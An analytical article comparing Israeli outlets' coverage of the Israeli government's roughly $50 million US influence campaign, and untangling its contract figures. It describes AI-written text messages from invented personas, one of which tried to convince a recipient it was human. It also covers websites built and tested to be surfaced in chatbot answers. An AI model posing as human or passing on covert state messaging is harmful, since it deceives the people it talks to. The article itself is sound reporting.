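# Israeli press coverage of the government's $50 million campaign to change US public opinion

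## The campaign and the American reports that disclosed it

In 2025 and 2026 the Israeli government hired a group of American companies to improve its standing with the US public. The companies sent AI-written text messages, built websites meant to appear in the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, bought advertising from a conservative broadcaster and worked with social media influencers. The Wall Street Journal described the campaign on 18 July 2026, and Globes, Ynet, Walla, the Jerusalem Post and Calcalist reported the story in Israel within a day or so. Much of what the Journal printed had already appeared piecemeal, mostly in smaller American publications, so what the Israeli outlets added has to be judged against those earlier reports as well as the Journal's.

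Israelis call this kind of work *hasbara*, Hebrew for "explanation". Elia-Shalev, in *Will Quadrupling Israel's PR Budget Help Its Image Woes?*, equates it with public diplomacy, the effort to present a country's case abroad. The term can cover independent supporters as well as the state, according to *The Eighth Front*, a long study by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank critical of Israeli policy. The campaign described here is a government campaign.

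So much of the campaign is public because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, or FARA. People who work at the order, request or direction of a foreign government to influence American policy or opinion must register with the Justice Department, file their contracts, payments and materials, and label those materials with the sponsor's name. AIPAC, the best-known pro-Israel lobby, does not register, on the grounds that Americans fund it and no foreign government directs it. For decades Israel relied mainly on such groups. After the Hamas attack of October 2023 it began to hire American firms directly, and the Quincy Institute counts 17 new firms that registered to work for Israeli interests in 2024 and 2025.

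### The order of disclosure

The central contractor is Brad Parscale, who ran the digital side of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and managed the 2020 campaign until Trump's team replaced him. Parscale flew to Israel in late 2024 to pitch his companies to the government, according to the Journal article as reported by Ynet, the news site of the daily Yedioth Ahronoth. His firm Clock Tower X registered as a foreign agent on 18 September 2025, with the advertising group Havas as go-between.

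Reporters noticed the filings within two weeks. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) and JTA's *Israel's secret Esther Project* (2025) both appeared on 30 September. JTA, the Jewish news agency, described Parscale's plan to shape chatbots' output and found a second contractor's filings on a separate project to pay American influencers. Mediaite's *Former Trump Campaign Manager Registers as Foreign Agent for Israel* cited the Quincy Institute for the terms of Parscale's contract, which called for content aimed at Gen Z and at least 50 million hits a month. Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* reported the chatbot plan to Israeli readers while the filings were still new. On 6 October, the money-in-politics site Sludge covered three newly formed contractors together in *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and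 ChatGPT* (2025).

The contracts were already public when the Israeli daily Haaretz wrote about them in November 2025. The New Arab's *Israel funds AI, church and VR propaganda campaigns to rebuild US support* summarizes the Haaretz report, which traced the payments through Havas's German subsidiary and called the chatbot work the first known attempt by a state to manipulate chatbots' output. That judgement seems to have been Haaretz's main addition to what was already known.

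Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* disclosed the text messages on 9 February 2026. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine, did more of the early reporting than any other outlet. In February it also named two of the websites written by Parscale's team. On 3 April, *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) followed the network's output on the Iran war. Later that month, Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* explained how the team wrote the websites for chatbots to find. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* also reported on the sites.

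On 28 May The Intercept (2026) published a joint investigation with Responsible Statecraft, which ran its version as *Trump pal funneled millions of Israeli gov't cash into US media*. The investigation was based on a new FARA filing that listed whom Clock Tower X had paid. The filing was probably the most important document in the sequence, because it tied the texts to a specific company, Sparkfire.

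Time magazine's article on the influencers appeared on the evening of Monday 13 July, according to Raw Story's *Rattled White House fears ex-aide took millions for op* (2026). The Ynet account dates it to Tuesday, presumably because of the time difference. The article relied heavily on anonymous officials, some of whom suspected the campaign of working against US talks with Iran. Vice President JD Vance repeated the accusation on Joe Rogan's podcast that week, and Parscale rejected it in the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance's claim of Israeli influence campaign*.

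The Journal published its article, by Maggie Severns, Josh Dawsey and Natalie Andrews, on the evening of Saturday 18 July, US time, five days after Time's. Like the earlier reports, it drew on FARA filings, and it added on-the-record interviews. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, the filings showed at least six firms and at least three dozen newly registered agents, many of them marketing people. Reports published before July had already covered the texts, the websites, Sparkfire and the advertising at Salem Media, the conservative broadcaster. The Journal added a much larger figure for Parscale's contract, a sense of how many texts had gone out, a recipient who spoke under her own name, and answers from several of the contractors. Those answers matter because neither Parscale nor Sparkfire had responded to the May investigation. The Israeli Foreign Ministry did not respond to the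 Journal's interview requests, and it had not answered Axios in April either.

### The text messages

The texts come from "Emma", "Sarah" or "John", who claim to belong to a group called Friends for Peace and ask for an opinion. In January, a typical opening said the group was "gathering views on Israel today". A later one asked how the peace talks with Iran would affect global security. Ynet reports millions of messages. WBUR's *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026), a notice for a radio interview with Severns, refers to millions of Americans' phones. That is a bigger claim, because one conversation can include many messages.

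If the recipient answers, a conversation follows in which the sender offers links to websites and videos that Clock Tower X made. One video claims that the reported suffering in Gaza is fabricated. Sparkfire, which manages the texts, calls its main service the "flywheel". According to Responsible Statecraft, the AI sends a personalised message and analyses the resulting exchange, then Sparkfire stores the data and uses it to aim further messages at the same person. Parscale told the Journal that one goal of his work was to find out what worries people most about Israel, counter those concerns, and report the responses to the Israeli government. Responsible Statecraft had noted in February that his contract included monthly "sentiment analysis" of American audiences, and the texts would be one way to supply it.

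Beth Surdut, a Jewish artist, received one of the messages in June. It asked for her opinion on Israel, and she replied. After a while she noticed that each new text reworded what she had just written. When she told the sender that she did not think it was a real person, it tried to persuade her that it was. She looked for a Friends for Peace website and found none. She told the Journal that she did not want to have a conversation with an AI, even for a cause she believed in.

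Her description fits what Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had seen in other people's messages months earlier. Iorio read a number of the exchanges for Responsible Statecraft and found that some replies summarized what the person had just said, then added an item from what looked like a prepared list. Iorio could not tell whether a chatbot was writing the replies or a human was picking them with a software tool, but did not consider the result a genuine conversation in either case. Sparkfire told the Journal that human team members take part throughout and deal directly with recipients. That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict Surdut or Iorio, because a person who supervises or selects machine-written replies is also involved. The company did not say how many of the messages a human writes.

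Friends for Peace does not appear to exist as a nonprofit or a company. When the Journal asked Parscale whether it was a real organisation, he asked how the reporters defined one. Until mid-December, the senders had used the name "Partners in Peace", which also belongs to a programme of the National Collegiate Honors Council, and the council received calls from puzzled recipients.

In February the connection to Parscale was still an inference, though well supported. Responsible Statecraft had collected dozens of messages sent from four phone numbers to recipients in states from California to Florida, and the links in them repeatedly led to Clock Tower X's material. In one exchange the sender acknowledged the support of Clock Tower X "on behalf of the State of Israel". The payments to Sparkfire in the May filing removed most of the remaining doubt.

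A FARA lawyer, who spoke to the magazine anonymously, said that if Clock Tower X was behind the texts, each should carry the sponsor's notice in the message itself. The firm plainly knows the rule, since the emails from its Allyvia address that it filed with the Justice Department, one of them dated 22 April, bear the full notice naming the State of Israel (Clock Tower X, 2026). It is for the Justice Department to decide whether the missing notice in the texts breaks the law, and the lawyer expected it to do no more than send a letter asking the firm to comply.

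### Websites written for chatbots

Allyvia.org, a site about the benefits of the US–Israeli alliance, is one of several related sites. Axios counted nine, including paxpoint.org, on Israel's commitment to peace, and factsignal.org, on the designation of Hamas as a terrorist organisation. Responsible Statecraft, citing the journalist Jack Poulson, reported at least eleven. The higher count includes Allies for Peace, which is also a YouTube channel, so the two outlets may have used different criteria for what to count.

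The sites are written mainly for chatbots, many of which search the web before they answer. The aim is for chatbots to find these pages when someone asks about Israel. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built a mock AI platform and tested whether it drew on the sites. The team concluded that such systems favour well-sourced, factual and tightly structured text, and wrote accordingly. Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly and that one can only make sure "your facts are eligible to be part of" its answer. Companies do roughly the same thing to rank well on Google.

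The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), a follow-up that came out ten days after the Journal's article, reports that Parscale's operation has posted hundreds of articles since October 2025. One asserts that most journalists in Gaza had ties to terrorist organisations. Another questions the account of the death of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian whom Israeli forces killed in 2024. Shaw found that the network was publishing coordinated articles about the war with Iran within days of the US and Israeli attack in late February 2026.

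The Journal reported that chatbots sometimes shared links to Allyvia and similar sites. The sites carry the FARA notice, which Parscale has emphasized. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Washington Examiner, arguing that his filings were public. He has a point about the filings, but the notice is of little use to someone who encounters the material through a chatbot. Responsible Statecraft pointed out that this person would have to ask for the source, open the link and scroll to the bottom of the page.

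### Salem Media and the influencers

Salem Media is a Christian conservative company that carries hosts such as Hugh Hewitt, Scott Jennings and Lara Trump. Parscale is its chief strategy officer. His first contract with Israel called for integrating Israel's messages into Salem's outlets. Ynet and the business daily Calcalist both reported this clause from the Journal's article. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a podcaster himself, asked the Journal how a registered foreign agent could be running the second-largest conservative talk network. Salem's vice president for communications, Ashley Evdokimo, also registered as an agent for Israel, in October 2025.

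Salem and Parscale replied that they do not pay hosts to say anything in particular about Israel, and that the money, a little over $500,000, was spent on online advertising. David Santrella, Salem's chief executive, added that the hosts had made their careers by speaking their minds. The May filing supports the claim about advertising. The reply does not explain the contract clause, but no reporter has identified a host who took money or instructions. Many of these hosts backed Israel long before Parscale had a contract, and their broadcasts would probably sound much the same without it.

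Accounts differ on Parscale's role in paying influencers. Three people familiar with the campaign told Time that firms Parscale oversaw, owned or had created ran private group chats where conservative influencers "receive suggested language for posts", according to the article as quoted by Common Dreams. The firms then paid the influencers according to how many people saw and reacted to the posts. Parscale told the Journal that he had not hired influencers for Israel, although he is an investor in Influentable, which pays influencers for posts. Both accounts could be literally true if another firm in the network did the hiring. One influencer, Eyal Yakoby, told Time that he had taken money to combat antisemitism online and had never promoted a view he did not already hold.

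The Journal's documents show that a company owned by Stefanie and Caleb Rouse, evangelical influencers who post about marriage and prayer, received $4,500 from an Israeli contractor for "strategic marketing promotion". Yoav Davis, who founded the Instagram page Jews_of_NY, runs a marketing firm with an Israeli contract. He praises Israel's treatment of gay people, which the Journal interpreted as an appeal to the American left. Davis does not disclose whether Israel has paid for any posts or travel. The records of payments to influencers' companies do not specify whether the money was for posts, and neither Davis nor the Rouses responded to the Journal.

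### The church campaign

Show Faith by Works, a group founded in July 2025, had the most elaborate plan on paper. It proposed to reach about four million people in the American Southwest, mainly megachurch members and Christian students, by "geofencing", which here meant sending messages to phones in or near churches and campuses. The messages were meant to build goodwill towards Israel and associate the Palestinian population with extremists. The group's filings named the actor Chris Pratt and the basketball player Steph Curry as ideal spokesmen. Pratt's representative told the Journal that nobody had been in touch, and Curry's did not reply.

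Little of this seems to have happened as planned. Chad Schnitger (spelled Schnittger by Ynet), the group's founder, wrote to the Journal that the group had since changed direction and put most of the budget into a mobile museum with video displays. A FARA filing like this is good evidence of what a contractor offered to do for Israel but much weaker evidence that the contractor did it.

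## Translation, summary and original reporting in the Israeli coverage

Seven Israeli outlets ran eight articles on the Journal's findings. One is a translated report, which republishes the Journal's article in Hebrew under the original bylines. The other seven are summary reports, in which the outlets retell the findings themselves. None of the eight contains any sign of original reporting on the campaign, which would require facts, documents or interviews that the outlet obtained itself.

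A summary can add useful information from other sources. The Jerusalem Post, for example, included a newer poll than the Journal did. More often, the Israeli summaries changed something in the Journal's account, and some of the changes affect what a reader would believe about the campaign. Speed may have been a factor, since the Journal's article appeared at 4 am on Sunday 19 July, Israeli time, and the first summaries were online before noon.

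### The Globes translation

The one translation is Globes' *הניסוי הישראלי לשינוי דעת הקהל בארה"ב שמוערך ב־50 מיליון דולר* ("The Israeli experiment to change public opinion in the US, estimated at $50 million", 2026), which went online at 16:03. Its byline names the three Journal reporters, in Hebrew letters, and their newspaper. Globes has a standing section for articles from the Journal, so the translation was probably routine.

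Globes took the word "experiment" from the Journal's headline, *Israel’s $50 Million Experiment to Change U.S. Public Opinion* (Severns, Dawsey and Andrews, 2026), though an Israeli reader might see it as Globes's own dig at the government. The subheading also follows the English closely, listing influencers, Trump insiders and millions of AI texts in the same order. One verb is slightly stronger in Globes. The government is trying to "shore up" its reputation in the Journal and to rehabilitate its image in Globes, which suggests that more of the damage has already happened.

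The visible change is in the sum, which the Journal's headline gives as $50 million and Globes gives as "estimated at" $50 million. Globes' editors may have been reluctant to vouch for a round number from another paper's headline. The wording makes the figure seem less certain in Hebrew, and whether that is justified depends on what the $50 million counts.

The body of the article is behind a paywall, so a reader without a subscription cannot check whether Globes cut anything, how it translated the more barbed phrases, or whether an editor added a line for Israeli readers. The page's metadata lists the article's length as 1,302 words. The same text would have more words in English, because Hebrew attaches "the", "and" and "to" to the word that follows. The length therefore suggests a complete or nearly complete translation, but a word count alone cannot confirm this.

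### Ynet's "quixotic" operation

Ynet's Hebrew article *סמסים מ-AI ב-45 מיליון דולר* (2026), published at 11:40, is the earliest of the six whose publication times are known. Its full headline means "AI text messages for $45 million: this is what the 'quixotic' influence operation in the US looks like".

Ynet made the Journal's judgement of the campaign harsher and much more prominent. In their fourth paragraph, Severns and colleagues called the attempt to turn American opinion around "a somewhat quixotic effort". Ynet put "quixotic" in its headline and repeated it under the main photograph, both times without the "somewhat". In the text, it explained the word as meaning naive and unrealistic, which leaves out the noble aim that "quixotic" also implies. The quotation marks in the headline do tell readers that the judgement is somebody else's, but Ynet offered no argument or evidence of its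 own for the harsher version.

The article also combines two investigations. Its second paragraph summarizes Time's findings from earlier that week, including the emphasis on young conservatives and Trump's MAGA supporters, then presents the Journal's contract figure as the new development. This helps readers who missed the Time article, but it makes it harder to tell which claims rest on the anonymous officials Time spoke to and which on the Journal's filings and interviews with named sources.

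The version Ynet's English site published at 13:47 is the fullest of the English summaries. It keeps many details the others left out, such as Beth Surdut's conversation with the texting software and Netanyahu's meetings with conservative influencers on at least two recent visits to the United States. It also keeps US Vice President Vance's public accusation against the campaign, but moves it from the Journal's fifth paragraph to near the end. The Jerusalem Post, CTech and the two Russian-language sites do not mention Vance, possibly because the accusation had already been in the news for days.

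### What the other summaries stressed

Walla's *משפיעני רשת ומניפולציות ב-AI* (2026) followed at 12:39. Its full headline translates as "Online influencers and AI manipulations: this is how Israel's influence operation in the US worked". It emphasizes methods and gives no sum of money. "Manipulations" seems to be Walla's choice. The closest wording in the Journal's opening is Vance's charge that some Israeli officials were "manipulating" American opinion. The title Walla set for browser tabs has "AI messages" instead, perhaps because Walla reconsidered the word or a different editor wrote that title.

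The Russian-language site NEWSru.co.il also published quickly, at 11:56. The headline of its article, *WSJ* (2026), translates as "WSJ: Israel allocated $50 million for an attempt to change public opinion in the US". It stresses the money, and the word "attempt" adds some doubt about the outcome, which the article returns to in its last line. NEWSru.co.il ran the piece in its press digest, named all three Journal reporters in the first paragraph and linked to their article. It also named Clock Tower X, which Ynet's English version did not, so its readers could look up the name in the American filings.

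MigNews, another Russian-language site, published the shortest summary, at 18:59. Its title, *WSJ раскрыла детали кампании Израиля по влиянию на общественное мнение в США* ("WSJ revealed details of Israel's campaign to influence public opinion in the US"; Bavira, 2026), emphasizes the disclosure and is neutral about the campaign. In the text, however, Bavira called the campaign "alleged", which is misplaced caution because the contractors themselves registered the work with the US Justice Department. Bavira also dated the $45 million contract to September 2025, although the Journal described it as recent. Bavira reported that about thirty US citizens had registered as agents, while the Journal reported at least three dozen people. This discrepancy probably comes from translating "dozen" as the Russian word *desyatok*, which looks like the natural translation but means ten. The article's illustration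 is credited to ChatGPT.

The Jerusalem Post emphasised the money, both in its opening sentence and in a subheading about record spending on hasbara. It also added more to the Journal's report than any other outlet. The Journal had cited a March Pew Research Center poll in which some 60% of American adults had an unfavourable view of Israel. The Post cited a July Pew poll in which 42% had an unfavourable opinion of Israelis and 69% had an unfavourable opinion of the Israeli government, a useful distinction because the government is paying for the campaign. The Post also took details of Parscale's work from Time, including a commitment to produce 100 original pieces of content a month, and printed his denial that he had ever worked to undermine Trump or Trump's ceasefire proposal.

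The Post was also careless. It placed the American midterm elections in September (they are in November), a sentence about Time's findings stops in the middle, and some of its sums are wrong. It wrote that the Rouses, the evangelical influencers, had refused to comment, when they had not replied. More seriously, it called the public chatbots that sometimes shared links to Allyvia.org "Parscale's AI bots", and seems to have confused them with Parscale's own texting software. Links sent by a contractor's own software are advertising, but an independent chatbot that shares them puts the contractor's material into an answer that people may take for neutral. The Post's readers would have missed this more interesting finding.

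CTech, the English-language technology site of the business daily Calcalist, emphasized AI in its headline, *Israel’s new influence campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion*. It presented the campaign as part of a new reality in political persuasion, in which governments use automated conversations "at unprecedented scale". This is the most analytical passage in any of the summaries, but CTech didn't support it by comparing the campaign with earlier ones, and it attributed its broader concerns to unnamed "critics". It also left out Surdut, which is strange in an article about the technology, because her account is the Journal's best evidence of what one of these conversations is like.

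Ynet, Walla, CTech and The Jerusalem Post all retold the Journal's article, but they differed on the scale of the texting. The Journal reported millions of texts, and only Ynet repeated that figure accurately. Walla and CTech, like WBUR, made the larger claim that millions of Americans had received texts. The Jerusalem Post reported that thousands of US citizens had.

### Quotations that passed through Hebrew

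Ynet's editors translated the English version of its article from the Hebrew, so quotations from American speakers and documents went from English into Hebrew and back again. Readers of the English version would have had trouble spotting this problem. The clearest sign is that a sample conversation between an American and the texting software is labeled "translated from Hebrew".

Ynet's wording differs from that of The Jerusalem Post, which quoted the Journal's English. In the Post, Parscale's contract called for "integration of narrative messaging into Salem Media Network properties and aligned distribution channels". In Ynet, it called for "integrating narrative messages into Salem Media assets". The Hebrew word for "properties" also means "assets", so this is what one would expect from translation into Hebrew and back into English. Parscale's companies were "the largest thing outside of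 Fox News" in the Post and "the biggest thing outside Fox News" in Ynet.

Coverage of the church campaign indicates that the Post has the original wording and Ynet has an altered version. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel wants to hire Chris Pratt and Steph Curry*, published months before the Journal's article, quoted directly from the contractor's filing, which promised "positive associations" with Israel. The Post uses the same phrase, while Ynet has "positive connections".

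Most of these changes do not distort the meaning. The change to the contract's wording matters more, because someone who searched the American filings for Ynet's phrase would not find it. The change to Vance's accusation matters most. The Journal reported in its own words that he had accused the campaign of trying to undermine US negotiations to end the Iran conflict, but Ynet put nearly the same words inside quotation marks, which makes the paraphrase look like a direct quotation. Ynet also quoted some of Vance's own strong words from the podcast, at greater length than the Journal's opening did, including his remark that the war would go on "not towards any objective".

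The altered wording also helps to trace the source of CTech's article. CTech repeats Ynet's version of the contract clause word for word, including "assets". It also uses Ynet's version of the question in the text messages, which changed talks that the US and Israel were holding with Iran into "the U.S.-Israel peace talks with Iran". Both articles open with Emma, Sarah and John, while the Journal's opens with only Emma and Sarah. Two translators working separately would be unlikely to match so closely, so CTech probably worked from Ynet's English text. That would make its article a summary of a translation of a summary of the Journal's report. Ynet and Calcalist belong to the same media group, and there is nothing improper about sharing material.

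Errors can enter at each step. CTech described the campaign's audience as supporters of "former President Donald Trump", who was in office at the time. It also softened a question from Steve Bannon, reporting that he had asked how a conservative network could be "connected to" a foreign agent when he had asked how a foreign agent could be running it. CTech's wording is closer to the truth, because Parscale is Salem's chief strategy officer and David Santrella runs the company.

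### Chris Pratt and Steph Curry

Press accounts of the church campaign that mention Chris Pratt and Steph Curry can be checked against the contractor's own slides. Show Faith by Works gave the Israeli government a plan that listed both men as possible "Christian Celebrity Spokespeople", along with the actor Jon Voight, the former American football player Tim Tebow and several megachurch pastors.

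Responsible Statecraft asked about the list soon after the filing became public. Chad Schnitger, the group's founder, replied that it had not contacted any of the celebrities and that the slides were an early planning document. Voight's publicist did not know of an offer either. FOX 10 Phoenix's *How this $3.2 million Israeli campaign will digitally target Arizona Christians* similarly reported that the firm had apparently given up on celebrities. These reports had more or less settled the question before the Journal took it up, and the denial from Pratt's representative confirmed the answer.

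The subheading of Ynet's Hebrew article lists the campaign's methods, ending with "the recruitment of the influencers: 'Chris Pratt and Steph Curry – ideal'". This isn't quite a claim that anybody recruited the two men, though a hurried reader would probably take it as one. The English version's summary line goes further, referring to "even approaching" them. But the text of the English version describes only a plan to approach influential people, with Pratt and Curry as examples of ideal spokesmen, and it includes the denial from Pratt's representative.

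The summary line is almost certainly false about Pratt and unsupported about Curry. Curry's representative did not answer the Journal, but Schnitger's earlier statement covered everyone on the list. Ynet may not have intended to mislead, since whoever wrote the line had to fit a plan, two names and a denial into a few words, and the denial was the easiest to drop. It is still the version most people will have seen, because search engines and social networks tend to display the summary line and not the denial, which appears more than twenty paragraphs below it.

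The Jerusalem Post handled this better. It wrote that the group "intended to reach out" to big names such as Pratt or Curry and had since changed its plans, but it left out the denial. CTech and the Russian-language sites mentioned neither man. The exaggeration also appears outside Israel. Responsible Statecraft's own headline says Israel "wants to hire" the pair, which makes more of one slide than the article does.

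### What Israeli reporters could have added

Israeli outlets were better placed than the Journal to question the Israeli government, and original reporting would have been most useful there. Ynet reported that the Foreign Ministry had not responded to the Journal, but none of Ynet, The Jerusalem Post, CTech, NEWSru.co.il and MigNews mentions putting a question to the ministry itself. Reporters would have known whom to ask, because Responsible Statecraft had already named the ministry official who oversaw both the church contract and Parscale's work. Someone may have called and got no answer, but newspapers usually report that.

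A few days earlier, Ynetnews' *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) had summarized Time's article and quoted a complaint from Jerusalem that things had "only gotten worse". That complaint was the closest thing to a view from inside the government.

Haaretz, which followed the payments through Germany in a November 2025 report, does not seem to have published an article on the Journal's findings, and neither does The Times of Israel. This comparison does not cover Israel Hayom, Maariv or the broadcasters, and one of them may have done original reporting.

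| Outlet | Time on 19 July | Kind of report | What it adds to the Journal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ynet, Hebrew | 11:40 | Summary | Findings from Time; a harsher reading of "quixotic" |
| NEWSru.co.il | 11:56 | Summary | Nothing of substance |
| Walla | 12:39 | Summary | The word "manipulations" in the headline |
| Ynet, English | 13:47 | Summary, translated from Hebrew | Findings from Time; more of what Vance said |
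| Globes | 16:03 | Translation | "Estimated at" in the headline |
| Bavira, MigNews | 18:59 | Summary | Nothing of substance |
| The Jerusalem Post | Unknown | Summary | The July Pew poll; contract terms and a denial from Time |
| CTech | Unknown | Summary, probably of Ynet's English version | General commentary on AI and persuasion |

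## What the $45 million, $50 million and $730 million figures refer to

The Israeli reports contain four kinds of figure: budgets, which are money a government sets aside for a purpose; contract values, which are the most a contract provides for; payments, which are money that has changed hands; and estimates, which are totals that a reporter or researcher worked out, often by adding up the other kinds. Several outlets printed one kind of figure as if it were another. One headline made the text messages appear to cost about seven times the known payments for them, and another article reported money that Israel had only promised as money it had spent.

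| Figure | Kind | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.5 million a month | Contract value | Clock Tower X's original rate, from September 2025 |
| $6 million, then $9 million | Contract value | The first contract, before and after an update in December 2025 |
| Over $15 million | Payment | What Clock Tower X had received, according to its May 2026 filing |
| $6.5 million | Payment | What Sparkfire had received by mid-May 2026 |
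| $31.5 million | Contract value | The contract of 2 June 2026, for April to October |
| Over $45 million, or $46.5 million | Estimate | Clock Tower X's earlier receipts plus the June contract |
| $50 million | Estimate | Clock Tower X plus the smaller contractors |
| $150 million | Budget | The original hasbara allocation for 2025, worldwide |
| $730 million | Budget | Hasbara in 2026, worldwide |

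### How Parscale's contract grew

Clock Tower X's first contract, from September 2025, was worth $6 million for four months' work at $1.5 million a month. Within weeks of the filing, The Forward called it a "$1.5 million per month contract". Poulson reports in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* that the firm filed an update on 26 December raising the total to $9 million. Shaw found the same increase in the federal filings. At the original rate, the extra $3 million would have paid for two more months.

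In the next contract, Havas, Israel's go-between, agreed to pay $4.5 million a month, three times the original rate. Clock Tower X (2026) filed this contract with the Justice Department on 7 June. It consists largely of a list of seven monthly instalments, from April to October 2026, totalling $31.5 million. It is dated 2 June, so the payment schedule starts two months earlier. Havas wrote the date in the European order, as 02/06/2026, which an American could take for 6 February, but the official form confirms that it was June. The Journal was therefore right to call the deal recent, while MigNews had attached the new sum to the old agreement's date.

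None of these contracts is worth $45 million on its own. The Journal's "more than $45 million" is almost certainly a total for all of them, as is the more exact $46.5 million in the Quincy Institute's study. For its figure, the institute cites the June contract and The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026), which reported that Clock Tower X had received over $15 million from Havas. Adding $15 million to $31.5 million gives $46.5 million.

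The number therefore combines money that Havas had already paid with money it had promised for later, which makes it a reasonable estimate of what the whole arrangement would cost by the end of October 2026. Ynet and most later reports imprecisely call it the value of "the contract". The Quincy Institute is also slightly imprecise in describing the $46.5 million as a year's payments, because more than thirteen months separate the first registration from the end of the last instalment.

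The $46.5 million total may count the April instalment twice. The $15 million is $6 million more than the December update provided for, and The Intercept did not explain the difference. Israel may have extended the old contract again early in 2026. But Clock Tower X did not file its statement of receipts until 18 May, according to the index of filings at the U.S. Department of Justice, and by then Havas could already have paid the April instalment. Seven months at $1.5 million and one month at $4.5 million also come to exactly $15 million. If the $15 million does include the April instalment, the true total is $42 million. The Journal worked from the filings and reported more than $45 million, so the higher figure is more likely to be right.

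The $46.5 million figure has since appeared in the OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives*, an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, and in YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026), published on 2 October. Neither appears to confirm the figure independently, but the YAC News article suggests that the total had not grown again by the contract's final month.

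Time's figure of $1.5 million a month, which several Israeli articles repeated in July, is the rate under the first contract. By then the rate had been $4.5 million for more than three months. *Inside Israel's costly US influence operation* (Eichner, 2026) gave Time's figure on 17 July. Two days later Ynet's English summary printed it just before the Journal's $45 million, without explaining how the two figures were related. A reader who divided $45 million by $1.5 million would conclude that Parscale had a two-and-a-half-year contract. The June filing, which had been public for six weeks, showed that the monthly rate had tripled.

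### How the total reaches $50 million

The Journal counted at least six firms. Parscale's accounts for most of the money, and the other published contract values are small:

- Show Faith by Works, the group behind the church campaign, had a contract for $3.2 million.
- Bridges Partners, which ran the influencer programme called the Esther Project, could receive up to $900,000.
- Yoav Davis, of the Instagram page Jews_of_NY, had a deal worth $161,500.

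Together with the $46.5 million for Clock Tower X, these come to about $50.8 million. The Journal may have done the sum differently, but it very likely used numbers close to these to reach $50 million. Parscale's Clock Tower X contract accounts for more than 90% of the "$50 million experiment".

The smaller values are also less certain. An April article in The Jerusalem Post put the cost of a campaign aimed at evangelical churches at $4.1 million. If that campaign is the Show Faith by Works contract, the figure differs from the one the Quincy Institute took from the filings, though the total would still round to about $50 million. And a contractor doesn't always collect the full value. The public relations firm SKDK signed a $600,000 deal with Israel in April 2025, then dropped it in September, a day after Sludge reported that the work included a bot programme. The firm's filings show it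 received only $150,000.

Globes' wording, "estimated at" $50 million, was more accurate than the Journal's unqualified figure because the $50 million is a rounded total of payments, promises and upper limits. NEWSru.co.il wrote in its headline that Israel "allocated" $50 million, which is less accurate because it suggests that the government set aside a sum for this campaign. No such budget line has come to light, and the total comes from contracts that Israel signed at different times.

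The $50 million covers firms that registered as foreign agents, so it also seems to leave out a good deal of Israeli spending on American audiences, such as the advertising Israel buys directly from technology platforms. The Quincy Institute describes a campaign on Google, Meta and X, launched in June 2025, that cost around $45 million and denied that people in Gaza were starving. The Jerusalem Post's April article mentions a $50 million international advertising purchase, split across Google, YouTube, X and Outbrain. These may be two descriptions of the same purchase. The amounts are close to the Journal's figures by coincidence, and someone who searches for Israel's "$45 million" contract may well find the advertising and mistake it for Parscale's contract.

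### How much Israel had paid by July

The Jerusalem Post opened its summary of the Journal's article by saying that Israel had "paid at least $50 million" to US-based firms. Further down, it wrote that Parscale "was paid over $45 million". Neither statement could have been true in July unless Havas had paid months in advance.

Clock Tower X had last reported receipts of about $15 million, in its May filing. If Havas then paid every instalment on time, including July's, Clock Tower X had received about $33 million when the Post's article appeared. Even if the smaller contractors had collected everything they were owed, the total would have been under $40 million. If Havas kept to the schedule, the Post's statement may have become roughly true in the autumn, after the October instalment.

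The American outlet Axios probably also mistook a limit for a payment when it wrote in late April that Israel "has paid" Parscale's firm $9 million and had recently renewed the contract. The $9 million matches the contract value in the December update. Axios's figure may have been too low rather than too high, because the May filing suggests that the firm may already have received considerably more.

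The Post's second statement is also wrong about who got the money. Havas paid Clock Tower X, not Parscale personally, and the firm passed about $13 million of the first $15 million on to other companies. The Intercept traced most of it. Sparkfire received about $6 million. Portman Road Strategies, run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields, received just under $5 million for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. A Salem subsidiary received over $500,000 for advertisements, and Three Tech, a software developer, received nearly as much.

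That left Clock Tower X with about $2 million for its own costs and profit. Parscale may have earned more than this suggests, since some of the recipients are his own businesses, including an AI company called Eyesover. Nobody has published how much he personally earned from the work.

The breakdown also affects a comparison Ynet took from the Journal, between Parscale's contract and the fees of other Trump advisers who have worked for foreign governments. Most of Parscale's money went to subcontractors and advertising, while a lobbyist's fee pays mainly for the lobbyist's time. The contract looks about a hundred times as large as the other advisers' fees, which were typically tens of thousands of dollars a month. Clock Tower X kept an average of roughly $250,000 a month up to the May filing, which is still a lot more than the others received but makes the gap much narrower.

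### What the text messages cost

Ynet's Hebrew and English headlines put the price of the "AI text messages" at $45 million, but the article correctly gives that sum as the value of the whole contract, which also pays for websites, advertising and social media content. It reports that Sparkfire had received $6.5 million by mid-May. The Intercept's figure of $6 million presumably refers to the same payments, rounded down.

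Sparkfire's $6.5 million is about 14% of the full $46.5 million, but this probably understates the texts' share, because it compares what Clock Tower X had spent on texting by May with what the firm would receive by October. Sparkfire's share of the $15 million Clock Tower X had received by May was about 43%. If that share held, the texts would have cost about $20 million by the end of the contract. The June contract doesn't help to check this, because Havas labelled all seven instalments simply "Digital Advertising".

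The texts were the largest known expense in the campaign, so an editor had some reason to put them in the headline. But even this generous projection is less than half of $45 million.

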